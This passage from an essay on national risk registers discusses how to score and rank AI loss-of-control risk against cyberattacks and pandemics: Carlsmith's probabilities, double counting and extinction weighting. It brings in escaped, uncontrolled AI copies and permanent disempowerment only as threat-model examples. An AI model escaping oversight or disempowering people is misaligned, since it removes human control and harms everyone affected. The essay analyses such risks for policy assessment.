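or 13.5%. The last two steps, permanent disempowerment and its being an existential catastrophe, got 40% and 95%. That gave a total of about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's fourth step could be entered in a register as it is, since it has a likelihood and a minimum cost. But it covers about half a century, and a British official would need a figure for the next two or five years. Spreading the 13.5% evenly gives about 1.5% for each five-year period, but that figure shouldn't be used because the risk presumably changes as AI systems become more capable. His probabilities are also one person's judgements, with no past cases to check them against, whereas the cyber models at least start from real attacks.

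### Leaving the scores separate

Analysts who distrust all these conversions could publish a separate score for each dimension of harm without combining them. They would then rank one risk above another only if it scored at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. For example, a cyberattack that costs $1 billion but is over within a month would score higher on cost than an escaped AI copy that has cost nothing but that nobody can find. The escaped copy would score higher on persistence, so neither would rank above the other.

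This method produces a ranking less often as the number of dimensions grows. If scores on different dimensions are unrelated and never tie, there is a 50% chance that one of two risks will be worse on both dimensions when there are two. With seven dimensions, as in the British register, the chance that one risk will be worse on all of them falls to 1 in 64. The separate scores are still useful because they show differences that a combined figure would hide, but anyone dividing a budget will still have to weigh the dimensions against each other.

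Taking the highest score, as nuclear raters do, always produces an answer, but it assumes that a 4 on one dimension is as bad as a 4 on any other, which Mylius declined to assert. A loss of control that scored 5 for persistence and 0 for everything else would get the same overall score as a pandemic.

Officials could put outcomes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment in a separate top category instead of putting a price on them. Both a loss of control and an engineered pandemic could belong there. Because these outcomes are all about as bad as anything can be, officials could rank the risks in the category mostly by likelihood.

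Officials could compare these risks with ordinary ones by setting a limit on the chance of such an outcome and requiring action on any risk that exceeds it. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The limit for extinction would presumably be far lower. An escaped copy would then enter the category only if its chance of leading to such an outcome was more than negligible.

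### Counting the same damage twice

An uncontrolled AI system would probably cause harm in familiar ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario from the 2026 British register in which an attacker installs destructive software at a water company, which can then no longer monitor or control its systems. Recovery could take months, and people could die. If the attacker were an AI system that nobody could stop, the same event would count as both a cyberattack and a loss of control of AI.

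Two of the entries in the Delphi study overlap. The entry for weapons and cyberattacks covers people who use AI to do harm, and the entry for dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. They also warn against combining the probabilities. If the 18 risks that the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. But one disaster could count under several of these risks, and their causes are probably linked.

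A register can avoid the overlap by recording who directed the harm separately from how it happened. The table does this, using invented figures for expected annual damage in millions of dollars.

| | Cyber | Biological | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs the system | 150 | 40 | 0 | 190 |
| Nobody controls the system | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 40 | 290 |

A register with separate entries for cyberattacks ($200 million), biological attacks ($50 million) and loss of control ($100 million) would total $350 million. That is $60 million too much, because it counts the cyber and biological damage from uncontrolled systems twice. A table with one row for misuse, one row for loss of control and a column for each type of damage avoids this. Its rows compare misuse with loss of control, and its columns show where defences would help. Better security at water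 companies, for example, would reduce both figures in the cyber column, so officials who credited it only with stopping human attackers would undervalue it.

If a case moves from one row of the register to another, as when a thief loses control of a stolen model, analysts could record the damage before the change in the first row and the damage after it in the second.

### Does extinction outweigh everything else?

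An article in Homeland Security Newswire objects to including extinction in such calculations at all. It argues that once extinction is on one side, almost any sacrifice on the other becomes tolerable, so the conclusion should depend on probability.

Whether extinction outweighs every other harm depends on whose lives count. If analysts count only the eight billion people alive today, the number of expected deaths varies widely with the probability of extinction. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which would mean 240 million.

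The objection is much stronger if future generations count. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ future lives. On that figure, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of ten million lives and would outrank nearly every other entry in a register. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance by studying AI systems, so the ranking would depend on a guess.

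People who worry about extinction can answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. If the true probability is anywhere near 3%, loss of control deserves a high rank even if only present lives count, so the argument should be about the evidence for the 3%. The article's demand for evidence is reasonable, but extinction shouldn't be left out of the register until the evidence is good, because nobody can estimate the frequency of extinction from past cases.

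Extreme severity also doesn't automatically favour loss of control over misuse, because a person could use AI to cause a catastrophe of the same size. The pandemic scenario in the British register assumes that half the population falls ill, which is far short of extinction. If officials stopped there for pathogens but considered human extinction for loss of control, loss of control would rank first whatever the evidence showed. They could compare the risks consistently by using either the worst possible outcome for both or a reasonable worst case for both.
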